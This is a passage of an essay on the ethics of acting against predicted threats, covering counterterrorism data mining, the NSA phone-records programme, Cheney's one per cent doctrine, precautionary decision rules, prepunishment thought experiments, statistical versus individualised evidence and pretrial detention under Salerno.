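Jonas and Harper's 2006 case against predictive data mining rests largely on the rarity of terrorism. A bank can train software to recognise card fraud because it has a huge number of examples, and criminals often repeat methods that work. Terrorist attacks are few and differ from one another, so software has little to learn a reliable pattern from. For example, a program trained on the September 2001 hijackings might have flagged flight students, but the man who next attacked an American airliner, that December, carried a bomb in his shoe.

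They recommended starting with known suspects instead. Once the government was looking for Mihdhar and Hazmi, it could have followed ordinary connections, such as shared addresses and telephone numbers, towards other hijackers. Such a search begins with evidence about a particular person, and an investigator can check each new link.

The argument about scarce examples is weaker today than it was in 2006, because a modern language model can read a threat report and assess it much as an analyst would, without having seen thousands of attacks. But the agency would still have very few real attacks to test the model's accuracy against, so it might not discover that the model was overconfident until after a serious mistake.

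Following links far enough can also become mass surveillance. After 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' telephone records in bulk, including the numbers and times of calls but not the conversations. Analysts could start with a suspicious number, find every number it had been in contact with, and repeat the search from those numbers up to two more times. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, the search would reach 100 numbers at the first step, 10,000 at the second and 1,000,000 at the third, where the connection to the original suspect would mean very little.

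In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. A majority of the board considered the programme unlawful and recommended ending it.

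The White House disagreed about the law. A few days earlier, President Barack Obama had defended the programme's purpose by citing Mihdhar, who had called a known al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA had noticed the call but not that it came from inside the United States. The board considered the same example and mainly blamed the agencies' failure to share what they knew. The government already had the safe house's number, so it could start from that number and did not need a record of everybody's calls. Officials also argued that the records could show that a foreign plot had no American connection. That benefit is real but modest for so broad an intrusion. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and left the records with the telephone companies.

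AI could have helped more with the information the agencies already held. The FBI analyst who found the cable about Hazmi's flight had spent four weeks going through the files in her free time. Software with lawful access to both agencies' files could have gathered the records of the visa, the flight and Mihdhar's return in July within minutes. An official would still have had to decide that the search was urgent.

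The same software could have made the estimate on Iraq worse. Analysts often could not tell from CIA reports whether several of them came from one person, and the president's briefings attributed claims to multiple sources when nearly everything came from one. A program that only summarised the files would have found about 100 reports of mobile weapons factories that broadly agreed. A useful assistant would first have had to group the reports by source and remove those from the known fabricator. That would have left three sources for the factories in October 2002, two of whom had supplied only one report each.

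## Acting on a small chance of disaster: the one per cent doctrine

Vice President Cheney's one per cent doctrine came out of a briefing in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. The CIA had learned that Osama bin Laden had met a former senior official of Pakistan's atomic energy commission in Kandahar. *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a 2008 review by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron in the London Review of Books, adds that, according to a Libyan informant, the official's organisation had once offered to help Libya build nuclear weapons. Nobody at the briefing knew whether it had made al-Qaeda the same offer. In PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind reads from his account, in which Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response".

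An urgent response made sense in that case. A 1% chance of a bomb that would kill 100,000 people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, which easily justifies investigating a few scientists. But officials run into trouble if they apply the same reasoning to every lead. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration did not go that far, and some arithmetic shows why no government could.

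### A thousand leads

Suppose an agency has 1,000 independent leads, each naming a different person with a 1% chance of being right. About 10 of those people are real threats, so if the agency detains all 1,000, it detains about 990 people who pose no threat.

If the leads are not independent, the average stays the same but the likely result is worse. Suppose all 1,000 names come from one informant, and the list has a 1% chance of being entirely right and is otherwise entirely wrong. In that case, there is a 99% chance that the agency has detained 1,000 harmless people and stopped nothing.

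Treating a 1% chance as a certainty is also different from deciding that a 1% chance is enough to act on. Under the action-threshold formula, 1% is enough when the benefit of stopping a real attacker, B, is more than 99 times the harm of acting against a harmless person, C. An official who sets the threshold at 1% for that reason has still weighed B against C. Treating the probability as 100% sets the expected harm to harmless people, (1 − p)C, to zero, so the formula then justifies any action with any benefit. Waldron argues that the doctrine would even justify torturing a prisoner who has a small chance of knowing where a bomb is.

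The doctrine also leaves an agency with no way to set priorities. Suppose it has 20 further leads that each have a 40% chance of being right, but only enough staff to follow up 20 of the 1,020. If it takes the 20 best leads, it will find about eight real threats. If it treats all the leads as equally certain and picks at random, it will usually find none. Waldron recounts an episode from Suskind's book in which American officials suspected al-Qaeda of hiding the coordinates of landmarks in digital pictures. Soldiers flooded Grand Central Station in New York at various times in 2003, but the theory turned out to be almost baseless.

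### Weak and strong precaution

Cheney's reasoning resembles the precautionary principle, the view that serious possible harm can justify protective action before the evidence is conclusive. Regulators usually apply it to pollution, chemicals and food. In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) argue that the Bush administration adopted the principle in fighting terrorism, although its own head of regulatory policy had called the principle "a mythical concept, perhaps like a unicorn". They observe that the political right tends to favour precaution in national security and oppose it in environmental policy, while the left tends to do the reverse.

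A well-known weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. A similar rule for threat assessment would stop an agency from ignoring a lead merely because it was unproven, but would not specify what to do next. Critics call the weak form trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* replies that people have often used missing proof as an excuse for delay, and mentions asbestos as a hazard that regulators long disregarded.

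Strong forms of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. In 1998, scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, declared that whoever proposes a risky activity should have to show that it is safe. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends this approach because it makes firms research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt.

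That is a reasonable demand of a chemical company, which chose to make the product and can pay for tests. But nobody can commission a test to show that they won't attack someone next year. Stern and Wiener describe how the American and British governments put Saddam Hussein in a similar position by requiring him to prove that Iraq had no banned weapons. They would have suspected more weapons if he had disclosed some, and accused him of stonewalling if he had denied having any. A suspect asked about violent thoughts has a similar problem, because admitting them looks dangerous and denying them can look evasive. The United States applied a very strong form of precaution to people during the Second World War, when it interned Japanese-Americans without evidence that they posed a threat.

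### Every option carries a risk

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A regulator who approves a new drug quickly may expose patients to unknown side effects, while one who spends years testing it may let patients die waiting. A rule against every option that might cause serious harm would forbid both. Sunstein thinks people overlook this partly because they focus on one danger at a time, and on how bad it would be rather than how likely it is.

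The objection is especially strong when the precaution is surveillance of an individual. If a regulator bans a chemical, the harm from the ban is often uncertain and spread over many people, for example through higher prices or a worse substitute. But if an agency reads someone's messages for six months on a 1% suspicion, it certainly invades the privacy of a person who is 99% likely to be harmless. The agency may also misread a joke and have the person arrested. A rule that forbade any action that might seriously harm someone would forbid the surveillance at least as clearly as it would forbid leaving the person alone.

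Defenders reply that sensible versions of the principle apply only to severe threats, and that the risks of acting and of waiting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined the history of environmental and health regulation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he found that delay often led to serious and lasting harm, while the supposed cases of excessive precaution, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin, were mostly mild and easy to reverse.

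That record doesn't apply to security, where the excesses include the internment of Japanese-Americans and the invasion of Iraq. Steel's explanation for the delays doesn't apply well there either. He thinks regulators tend to wait because an influential party profits in the short term from a risky product, while the harm is uncertain or far away. People under surveillance usually have little influence and may not know they are being watched, so officials face much less pressure to hold back.

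### Reasoning from the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower form of precaution based on the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's example. One option will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, it makes sense to take the option without the bullet. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner accepts maximin only under four conditions:

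- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about what they could gain by taking the risk.
- The options they reject could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- The threats are realistic.

Surveillance of individuals seldom meets all four conditions. A lead with a known 1% chance fails the condition about probabilities, though a stranger's vague threat might satisfy it. The condition about gains is harder to meet. In the example, the person who gives up the chance of an extra $50 also avoids being shot. When an agency watches a suspect, the agency decides, but the suspect loses privacy, which the suspect may value very highly.

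Maximin can also recommend against surveillance, which its supporters would not want. Suppose an attack does 1,000 units of harm and surveillance does 1 unit to the person watched. Surveillance stops some attackers but misses others, so the worst case is 1,001 units of harm with surveillance and 1,000 without it.

| | Person is harmless | Attacker whom surveillance would stop | Attacker whom surveillance would miss |
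|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | −1 | −1 | −1,001 |
| Leave alone | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

The worst outcome in the table is an attack by someone the agency was already watching, so an agency that followed maximin would watch nobody. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case from Sven Ove Hansson, in which a chemical might save a dying lake but would harm the animals that drink from it. The worst outcome is that the lake dies anyway and the animals suffer too, so under maximin nobody should add the chemical. Worst-case reasoning supports a precaution only if the precaution is sure to prevent the worst case, and surveillance can't guarantee that an attack will be prevented.

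Minimax regret, an alternative rule, compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight and picks the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. The shortfall is at most 1 for watching and up to 999 for leaving the person alone, so the agency should watch. But the rule takes no account of probability. If detention did 400 units of harm and would stop some attackers, the rule would require the agency to detain the person even if the chance of an attack were one in a billion.

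Steel's more general criticism of Gardiner's approach, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, is that many decision rules will recommend a precaution that costs almost nothing and is sure to prevent a catastrophe. Gardiner's conditions therefore avoid Sunstein's paradox, but give little help when a precaution is costly or may fail.

### Consistency and proportionality

Steel's own answer to Sunstein is proportionality, the idea that it takes a more plausible and more severe threat to justify a more aggressive precaution. He divides this into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass that test.

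A precautionary rule can't consistently justify an intrusion that the same rule counts against. For example, the rule "restrict anything that might seriously harm a person" counts against detention, because detention seriously harms the person detained. A rule about threats to kill hundreds of people doesn't have this problem when an agency detains one suspect, but it might when the agency detains 990 harmless people, depending on whether that also counts as a catastrophe. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* criticizes him for leaving "catastrophic" and "irreversible" too vague to settle such questions. Steel says the principle could not justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, if no version of it could do so consistently.

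Efficiency is easier to apply. An agency should not tap a suspect's phone if it could learn as much from records it already lawfully holds.

The same review objects that Steel's approach would count a possible harm two or three times, because scientists would interpret the evidence cautiously and regulators would then judge it by a cautious rule. Threat assessment can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 1%, and the agency has set a low threshold of 3% because missing an attacker would be so bad. If the analyst raises the estimate to 5% for the same reason, the case crosses the threshold when it should not. AI systems should therefore report their best estimate of the probability. The weight given to each kind of error should affect only the threshold, where other people can see and dispute it.

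### Precaution compared with expected value

Expected value already gives weight to disasters, because the benefit of preventing one is so large. Suppose that watching a harmless person does 1 unit of harm, watching a would-be burglar does 5 units of good, and watching someone who plans a mass killing does 100,000 units of good. The table compares expected value with a simple precautionary rule, under which the agency watches anyone who poses a realistic threat of catastrophe, however small the probability.

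| Threat | Probability | Expected benefit | Expected harm | By expected value | By the precautionary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 60% | 3 | 0.4 | Watch | Rule does not apply |
| Burglary | 1% | 0.05 | 0.99 | Leave alone | Rule does not apply |
| Mass killing | 1% | 1,000 | 0.99 | Watch | Watch |
| Mass killing | One in a million | 0.1 | About 1 | Leave alone | Watch, if realistic |
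| Mass killing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No answer | Watch, if realistic |

The two approaches agree about the 1% chance of a mass killing but disagree about the one-in-a-million chance. If the agency watched a million people who each posed the smaller risk, it would do about a million units of harm to watch one real attacker, for a benefit of 100,000 units. The precautionary rule is also no help with the probable burglary, the kind of threat police deal with far more often.

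However, using expected value doesn't always lead to better treatment of innocent people. Suppose detention does 1,000 units of harm to a harmless person and still does 100,000 units of good when the person is planning a mass killing. If each person has a 1% chance of planning one, the expected benefit of detaining them is 1,000 and the expected harm is 990, so by this calculation the agency should detain all 1,000 people on its list. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to dispute the numbers or argue that people have rights that the calculation cannot override.

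The disagreement matters most when nobody knows the probability well. Sunstein recommends checking whether the decision would be the same across the whole plausible range. In the example of the mass killing, surveillance is worthwhile if the probability is above about one in 100,000. If analysts know only that it is between 0.1% and 5%, the agency can go ahead without a better estimate. If the range runs from one in ten million to one in 1,000, the calculation doesn't settle whether to go ahead. Some theorists would then treat each possibility as equally likely, which Sunstein calls arbitrary. Carelessly applied, that rule would give a complete stranger a 50% chance of attacking, because the stranger either will or won't attack.

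Precaution avoids this problem but creates another. If officials ignore probability once a threat counts as realistic, whether they act depends entirely on what they call realistic. The philosopher Martin Peterson has also argued formally that precaution in this sense conflicts with some basic conditions of rational choice, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his argument to cases with unknown probabilities.

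Both approaches are also open to manipulation. Someone with a grudge who reports that a neighbour has a knife may get little response, but could get a much bigger one by claiming that the neighbour has a nerve agent. An agency can resist this by assigning lower probabilities to claims of greater harm, since extreme claims are usually less likely to be true.

### Starting with a mild step

An agency could decide how far to go on a weak lead by using the economist Alan Randall's sliding scale, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. On this scale, stronger evidence of a more serious threat justifies a more powerful remedy. Randall adds that a remedy should ideally provide both protection and new evidence, and that officials can require less evidence for steps that are likely to teach them more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the related argument in 1974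 that when people are uncertain but may learn more later, a reversible option has extra value because it lets them change their minds.

A weak lead might therefore justify a second human review of what a colleague or an AI system has flagged. It might also justify a welfare check, a visit to see whether a person is safe or needs help. It would not justify detention, because the time a person loses cannot be given back.

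Suppose the agency checks its 1,000 leads in three steps. Each step uses new information, keeps 90% of the real threats and clears 90% of the harmless people.

| | Harmless people remaining | Real threats remaining | Share who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leads | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| After a second review | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| After a welfare check | 10 | 8 | 45% |
| After a targeted investigation | 1 | 7 | 88% |

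By the end, the agency has to consider severe action against about eight people instead of 1,000, and only one of them is harmless. A supporter of Cheney's doctrine would rightly point out that the agency has also cleared about three real attackers. It could reduce that number by clearing people less readily, but it would then have to make more visits and carry out more investigations. The checks also take time, which an agency may not have if the attack is tomorrow. Urgency can justify doing the steps faster or at the same time, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

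An AI system could apply the same scale to its own assistance. For a weak lead, it could help an official find innocent explanations or draft questions for a visit, but decline to draft an application for detention. Investigators of past crimes can also use the scale, but waiting is usually more dangerous when the harm has not yet happened, so a mild step is worth taking sooner in those cases.

### When mild steps add up

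This defence assumes that the steps stay mild. An early step can make a later one more likely even if the agency finds nothing, as in Los Angeles, where police contacts could add points to a person's score. An agency can prevent this by counting only what it found in a check, and lowering its estimate of the risk when it found nothing. A visit can also escalate if armed officers confront someone who is frightened or unwell at home, so it may be better to send a nurse or social worker.

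Repeated checks are another problem. If each check wrongly keeps 10% of harmless people under suspicion, and the results are independent, a harmless person checked monthly has a 72% chance of failing at least one check within a year. Twelve short visits may also burden someone more than a single long interview. Such steps can't be fully reversed either, since neighbours may remember a visit even after the police delete the file.

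The biggest danger is applying the three steps to too many people. They worked well on 1,000 leads because somebody had already narrowed the pool. Suppose an agency used AI to put 1,000,000 people through the same steps, and 100 of them were future attackers. About 1,000 harmless people and 73 attackers would face severe action, so only 7% of them would be real threats. The agency would also have visited about 100,000 homes. AI makes the first review so easy that an agency no longer has to choose whom to review, but the review is no less intrusive.

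Someone therefore has to add up the burden across everyone affected. Stern and Wiener note that the White House reviews the costs and benefits of health and environmental regulations in advance, and they propose a similar review of counterterrorism measures, covering both the risks these measures reduce and those they create. Mild measures need this review as much as severe ones, because each intrusion may seem too small for anyone to challenge in court.

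## Restricting people for what they may do: two thought experiments

Showing that a security measure does more good than harm doesn't settle whether it wrongs someone who has not yet done anything. Real forecasts and investigations usually differ in probability and stakes, so philosophers have invented cases that hold these fixed. In one, a policeman is sure that a driver will speed tomorrow but can punish him only today. In another, a court knows that most people in a crowd cheated, but not which ones.

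### A speeding fine in advance

The philosopher Christopher New described the driver, Algy, in 1992. Algy tells Ben, a traffic policeman in Alaska, that he will break the speed limit at 10.31 the next morning on a remote road that no patrol can reach in time. He offers to pay the fine now, and says that if Ben waits, he will flee and never pay. Algy is a well-known speeder, so Ben has no reasonable doubt that he will speed. Ben fines him, and Algy speeds the next morning.

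New thought Ben had done nothing wrong. He was mainly arguing with retributivists, who think courts should punish offenders because they deserve it, whether or not it leads to good results. His argument, which the blog post Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Prepunishment (Part One)* (2012) sets out, has three premises:

- Courts may punish people to make up for a wrong they commit.
- Punishment can make up for a wrong in advance, just as a buyer can pay for a television before or after delivery.
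- Ben's evidence is as good as the evidence that courts accept for past crimes.

The argument depends mainly on the television comparison. If the order of crime and punishment makes no moral difference, only a lack of proof normally stops us from punishing future crimes. *God and Prepunishment* (2011) quotes New calling the opposite view a "mere prejudice, attaching improper moral significance to an insignificant temporal fact".

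An obvious objection is that Algy is innocent when Ben fines him. Kaiserman, in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, replies that this depends on what "innocent" means. Algy isn't innocent in the sense of never speeding, or in the sense of having a blameless state of mind, since he already intends to speed. He is innocent only in the sense that he hasn't sped yet, and an objection based on that sense assumes what it needs to prove, that timing matters.

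Kaiserman also doubts that people can deserve things only for what they have already done. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission seems to deserve honours before leaving. If he backs out, many people would say he never deserved them. In many countries, a customer can sue before the delivery date if the supplier has made it clear that the goods will not arrive. This example is weaker than it looks, because the supplier has already let the customer down by refusing to deliver.

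### The chance to change one's mind

Saul Smilansky replied to New in 1994. He accepted that Ben could have enough proof, but objected that Algy could still decide not to speed. He argued that Ben should respect Algy as a person who makes his own choices, and so leave him a "window of moral opportunity". The argument works only if Ben owes Algy this chance even if Ben knows that Algy won't take it.

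New rejected that premise in 1995, answering that if Ben knows what will happen, waiting is "no more than an empty gesture". Ben has correctly predicted what Algy will choose, without denying that he can choose. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012), New also thought that taking Algy at his word could show him more respect than assuming he wouldn't do what he said.

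Kaiserman supports New by imagining that Algy has a time machine, which he could use to prevent his own past speeding but never will. Smilansky would presumably not want that ability to protect Algy from punishment for past offences, so he needs to explain why the ability to avoid a future offence should protect Algy.

New has the stronger argument about Algy, but only because Ben is certain that Algy will speed. Kaiserman accepts that it can make sense to give people a chance to stay innocent if, for all anyone knows, they may change their minds, which is true of practically every real forecast. Suppose Ben fines 100 drivers who each have a 95% chance of speeding tomorrow. About five of them would not have sped. If he fined 100 drivers who each had a 95% chance of having sped yesterday, about five of those would be innocent too. He could have avoided wrongly fining the first five by waiting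 a day, but waiting does not by itself clear anyone of a past offence.

If waiting would only leave some fines unpaid, Ben should wait. If someone might die because he waits, he has a strong reason to act early, but his aim then is to stop the crime rather than to punish it.

Even a certain forecast may not justify punishment if something milder would work as well. Kaiserman shows this with an argument about deterrence. Suppose that of every 100 would-be murderers, police could punish 60 after the crime and 20 only before it, and could never punish the other 20. If police punish only after the crime, a would-be murderer has a 60% chance of punishment. If they also punish the 20 in advance, anyone still unpunished when about to shoot knows they are not one of those 20, so their chance of punishment is 60 in 80, or 75%. But police could get the same 75% by sending the 20 a letter saying they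 had been identified, because anyone without a letter could draw the same conclusion. Kaiserman thinks advance punishment might still discourage people from starting to plan a murder, and concludes that nothing is wrong with it in principle, although the right conditions for it will probably never arise.

### Why prevention is not punishment

New's argument cannot justify detaining people to prevent crimes, even if it succeeds. The fine can make up for a wrong only if Algy speeds. If Ben had locked him up until noon, there would have been no offence to punish. New recognised that his argument ruled out punishments that would prevent the crime, such as executing a future murderer.

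Suppose police hold 100 people who each have a 70% chance of having committed an assault yesterday. About 70 of them are guilty. Police also hold 100 others who each have a 70% chance of committing an assault tomorrow if left free, and release them once the danger has passed. No one in the second group is guilty of the predicted assault, including the 70 or so who would have committed it.

Even if the probability and the time in custody are the same for both groups, police need a different justification for holding the second. They can say they are protecting other people, but not that the detainees deserve to be held. So whether the harm is past or future matters morally, because it determines which justifications are available, but this doesn't show that prevention always needs more evidence.

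### The rodeo with too few tickets

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised a different case, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer discusses in a draft chapter, *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001). The organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 spectators but find only 499 tickets in the box, so 501 people must have got in without paying. They pick one spectator and sue. They have no other evidence against this person, but there is a 50.1% chance that the spectator did not pay, and a civil court usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. Cohen thought a verdict against the spectator would still be profoundly unjust.

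One reason is that the same evidence would count against everybody there. If tickets cost $1 and the organisers sued all 1,000 people, they would collect $1,000 for a loss of $501, and 499 people would pay twice. The court could instead charge everyone 50.1 cents. The organisers would then recover exactly their loss, but about half of the money would come from people who had already paid. Schauer observes that this approach would be even less acceptable in criminal law. Few people would want a court to impose seven years in prison instead of ten because there was a 70% chance that the defendant was guilty.

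Greater certainty doesn't remove the problem. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 people had bought tickets. Any spectator would then have a 99% chance of being a gatecrasher, but it would still seem wrong to convict someone on that basis. Most people would be much more willing to convict on a video of somebody climbing the fence, even if such videos were also right 99% of the time.

### What makes evidence about one person

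Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that the missing element is a causal connection. In her main example, a taxi drives a woman off the road at night and she can't see its colour. The Red Cab company runs six of every ten taxis in town, which makes it 60% likely that the taxi was one of theirs. But the size of the fleet neither caused this particular accident nor resulted from it. Thomson describes three kinds of evidence that would have an appropriate connection:

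- A witness says the taxi looked red. If it was red, its colour explains what the witness saw.
- Red Cab held a drunken party for its drivers that evening. The party could explain why one of them caused the accident.
- A red taxi with a drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks away soon afterwards. The driver's drunkenness could explain both accidents.

Thomson argues that a jury relying only on the size of the fleet may well be right, but only by luck. She thinks people want individualised evidence because, if sound, it would guarantee that the verdict is right, and she sympathises with the feeling that it is unjust to hold someone liable without it.

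Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, propose a test called sensitivity. A finding is sensitive if the court would probably not have made it had the finding been false. If a spectator had paid, there would probably be no video of that person climbing the fence. But the ticket count would be almost the same, so a court relying on that count would still have found the spectator liable.

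The three philosophers do not think this is enough to justify the law's distrust of statistics. They argue that if you had to choose between two legal systems for your children, you should prefer the one that convicts fewer innocent people, even if the other relies on better kinds of evidence. They base their case for individualised evidence on incentives instead. If courts convict everyone in a crowd because most of them gatecrashed, someone deciding whether to buy a ticket has nothing to gain from buying one.

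In *A Ride on the Blue Bus*, Schauer replies that all evidence depends on probabilities and generalisations. He imagines a blind passenger who identifies a passing vehicle as a bus by its sound. The passenger's testimony is direct, but it relies on the fact that most vehicles that made that sound in the past were buses. Sighted witnesses make similar inferences without noticing.

Individualised evidence can also be less reliable than statistics. In an example Schauer takes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85% of a town's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. The probability that the witness is right is

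(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) ≈ 0.41.

The taxi was therefore probably green, although the only individualised evidence indicates that it was blue.

Schauer is right about this, and it is a good reason not to ignore base rates. But Thomson had already accepted that causal claims may ultimately rest on statistics and that eyewitnesses may be unreliable. She values individualised evidence for something other than a higher probability. Schauer's examples also do not weaken the argument about incentives, which concerns how people behave before any trial.

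### Can a forecast be individualised?

A future attack can't have caused any evidence yet, so a forecaster has no equivalent of the witness who saw a red taxi. But a forecaster may have evidence of a plan, which comes before an attack as the drunken party came before the accident. The same intention can also lead someone to make a threat and carry it out, so a threat may share a cause with the attack.

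Another of Thomson's examples shows that evidence about the future can be individualised. Alfred correctly predicts that Bert will lose a lottery, because Bert has only five of the 100 tickets. Alice correctly predicts that Bertha will lose another lottery, because the seller tore up the stub of Bertha's only ticket before the draw, so it could not win. Alfred relied on the odds, while Alice had found what would cause the loss. A personal risk score based on age and neighbourhood is like Alfred's prediction, while a discovery that someone has bought explosives and drawn a map of the target is more like Alice's. It is still weaker than hers, because the person could abandon the plan.

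Applying the causal and sensitivity accounts to common kinds of forecasting evidence gives mixed results.

| Evidence | Causal connection to an attack | Would it probably be missing if no attack were coming? |
|---|---|---|
| Age and neighbourhood | Weak or indirect | No |
| An old conviction for assault | Possible, if the same violent temper explains both | No |
| A threat | Yes, if it was sincere | Often not, since people also make threats that they don't mean |
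| Explosives and a map of the target | Yes | Usually |

A person's own threat can therefore be poor evidence that they will carry it out. Suppose that one in 20 people who make a certain kind of threat tries to carry it out. The other 19 make the same threat but never try, perhaps because they were angry or joking. Investigators can improve the forecast by looking for things that someone who was joking would be unlikely to have, such as a weapon, a date or a route. Even then, the person may later decide to give up, and a search can't reveal that in advance.

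The old conviction is a problem for Thomson's account. A violent temper might explain both a past assault and a future one, much as drunkenness explained two accidents in one evening. If that counts as individualised evidence, then much of what goes into a risk score might too. A temper somebody had ten years ago does seem a much weaker link than drunkenness ten minutes ago, but that makes individualisation a matter of degree.

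The argument about incentives is clearer. People can avoid being restricted for making threats or stockpiling weapons by not doing those things, but they can't change their age or past arrests. A score like Chicago's, which depended mostly on age, therefore gives them little reason to behave differently today. An AI system that combines all these factors into one number hides which ones people can control. It could instead list what the person has done separately from what it infers from people like them.

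### Some crime or this crime

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, give another reason to treat forecasts and verdicts differently. They think a profile, such as a record of burglary, can support the claim that a person commits some burglary at some time, but not the claim that the person committed a particular burglary.

In their example, past offenders make up 1% of the population but commit about 74% of burglaries, so a past record seems to multiply the odds of a suspect's guilt by 74. But the share committed by past offenders differs between kinds of burglary. It might be only 40% for daytime burglaries in wealthy areas, so a court that knows only the overall figure can't tell how much weight to give the record in a particular case. Di Bello and colleagues conclude that the record is not evidence of guilt. The example does show that a profile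 can be much weaker evidence than it looks, but their conclusion goes too far, because even 40% would multiply the odds by 40.

The distinction is more useful for explaining why profiles seem less objectionable in forecasts. A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial must consider whether that person will commit any new crime, and general statistics bear directly on that. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021), Schauer points out that real trials do not start with a defendant and then look for some act they may have committed, as the rodeo case seems to. But a forecaster often does start with a person and then consider what they may do. An agency may therefore have good reason to base a forecast on statistics that a court should exclude from a trial.

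Whether the statistics justify imposing anything on a person is a separate question. Di Bello and colleagues compare two people. One becomes more alert when walking into a high-crime area. The other has just been robbed, and restrains and searches one of two bystanders because of that bystander's ethnicity. They describe the alertness as a precaution and the search as an accusation without evidence. But an agency that detains someone as a precaution burdens that person far more than an alert pedestrian burdens anyone.

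The rodeo organisers could use their statistics more fairly by asking all 1,000 spectators to show their ticket stubs on the way out. This would take a few seconds per person and give the organisers evidence about individuals without accusing anyone in particular. An agency can likewise use group statistics to decide where to offer help or look more closely, but require evidence of what a person has done before restricting them. The drawback is that a dangerous person will sometimes stay free even though a good statistical model would have identified them.

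### Detention before trial

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the government may jail defendants before trial because they are dangerous. Prosecutors had charged Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro with racketeering and other crimes. They described Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family and offered wiretap evidence and two witnesses who would link him to murder plots. The prediction that he would endanger others therefore rested largely on evidence of what he had allegedly done.

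Under the Bail Reform Act of 1984, a judge could order detention if no conditions of release would reasonably assure the safety of other people. The government had to prove this with "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond a reasonable doubt". The court upheld the law by 6 to 3. The majority reasoned that detention was regulation, not punishment, because Congress had intended to prevent danger. It also stressed the law's limits: the law applied to people charged with serious crimes, gave them a prompt hearing with a lawyer and the right to question witnesses, required the judge to give written reasons, and allowed them to appeal.

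The standard of proof is less strict than it sounds. A judge can have clear and convincing evidence that someone has a 20% chance of hurting a witness, but the law does not set how high that risk must be to justify detention. Two judges could therefore agree about the risk and still disagree about whether to detain the person.

Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that Congress could get around the limits on punishment by calling a measure regulation. For example, it could find that unemployed people commit a large share of violent crime, then impose a night-time curfew on all of them. That law would restrict people for belonging to a group, much as a verdict against a random spectator would. Salerno's case is very different because the majority's safeguards included a hearing and evidence about him, not because the measure was called "regulation".

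Marshall also thought the detention violated the presumption of innocence. In 1979 the court had read the presumption narrowly, as a rule that makes the prosecution prove its case at trial. On that reading, it has little to do with detention before trial. Marshall read it more broadly, as a rule that the government must not treat people as criminals until it has convicted them, so it can't use an unproven charge as a reason to jail someone as dangerous.

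Neither reading fits a pure forecast well, because nobody claims that the person has already committed the predicted crime. Some legal writers have therefore proposed a presumption of harmlessness. If it were absolute, police could not stop a man on his way to a school with a gun. A more sensible version would require the state to prove that a person is dangerous, without counting the person's failure to prove otherwise as evidence. It would also bar the state from imposing anything as severe as detention on the basis of group membership alone.

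### Quarantine and compensation

Preventive detention may be more like quarantine than punishment. Health authorities can isolate someone with a dangerous infection even if they caught it by accident and have harmed nobody. The philosopher Derk Pereboom has used this comparison to argue that a state could detain dangerous people without claiming that they deserve it.

Someone who takes the comparison with quarantine seriously should also accept the limits placed on quarantine. Officials should choose the least restrictive measure that works, such as supervision at home, and end it as soon as the danger has passed. They should make detention as comfortable as safety permits, let the person see family and keep working where possible, and not record it as a conviction. Detention in a prison cell doesn't meet most of these requirements, even if the law classifies it as regulation.

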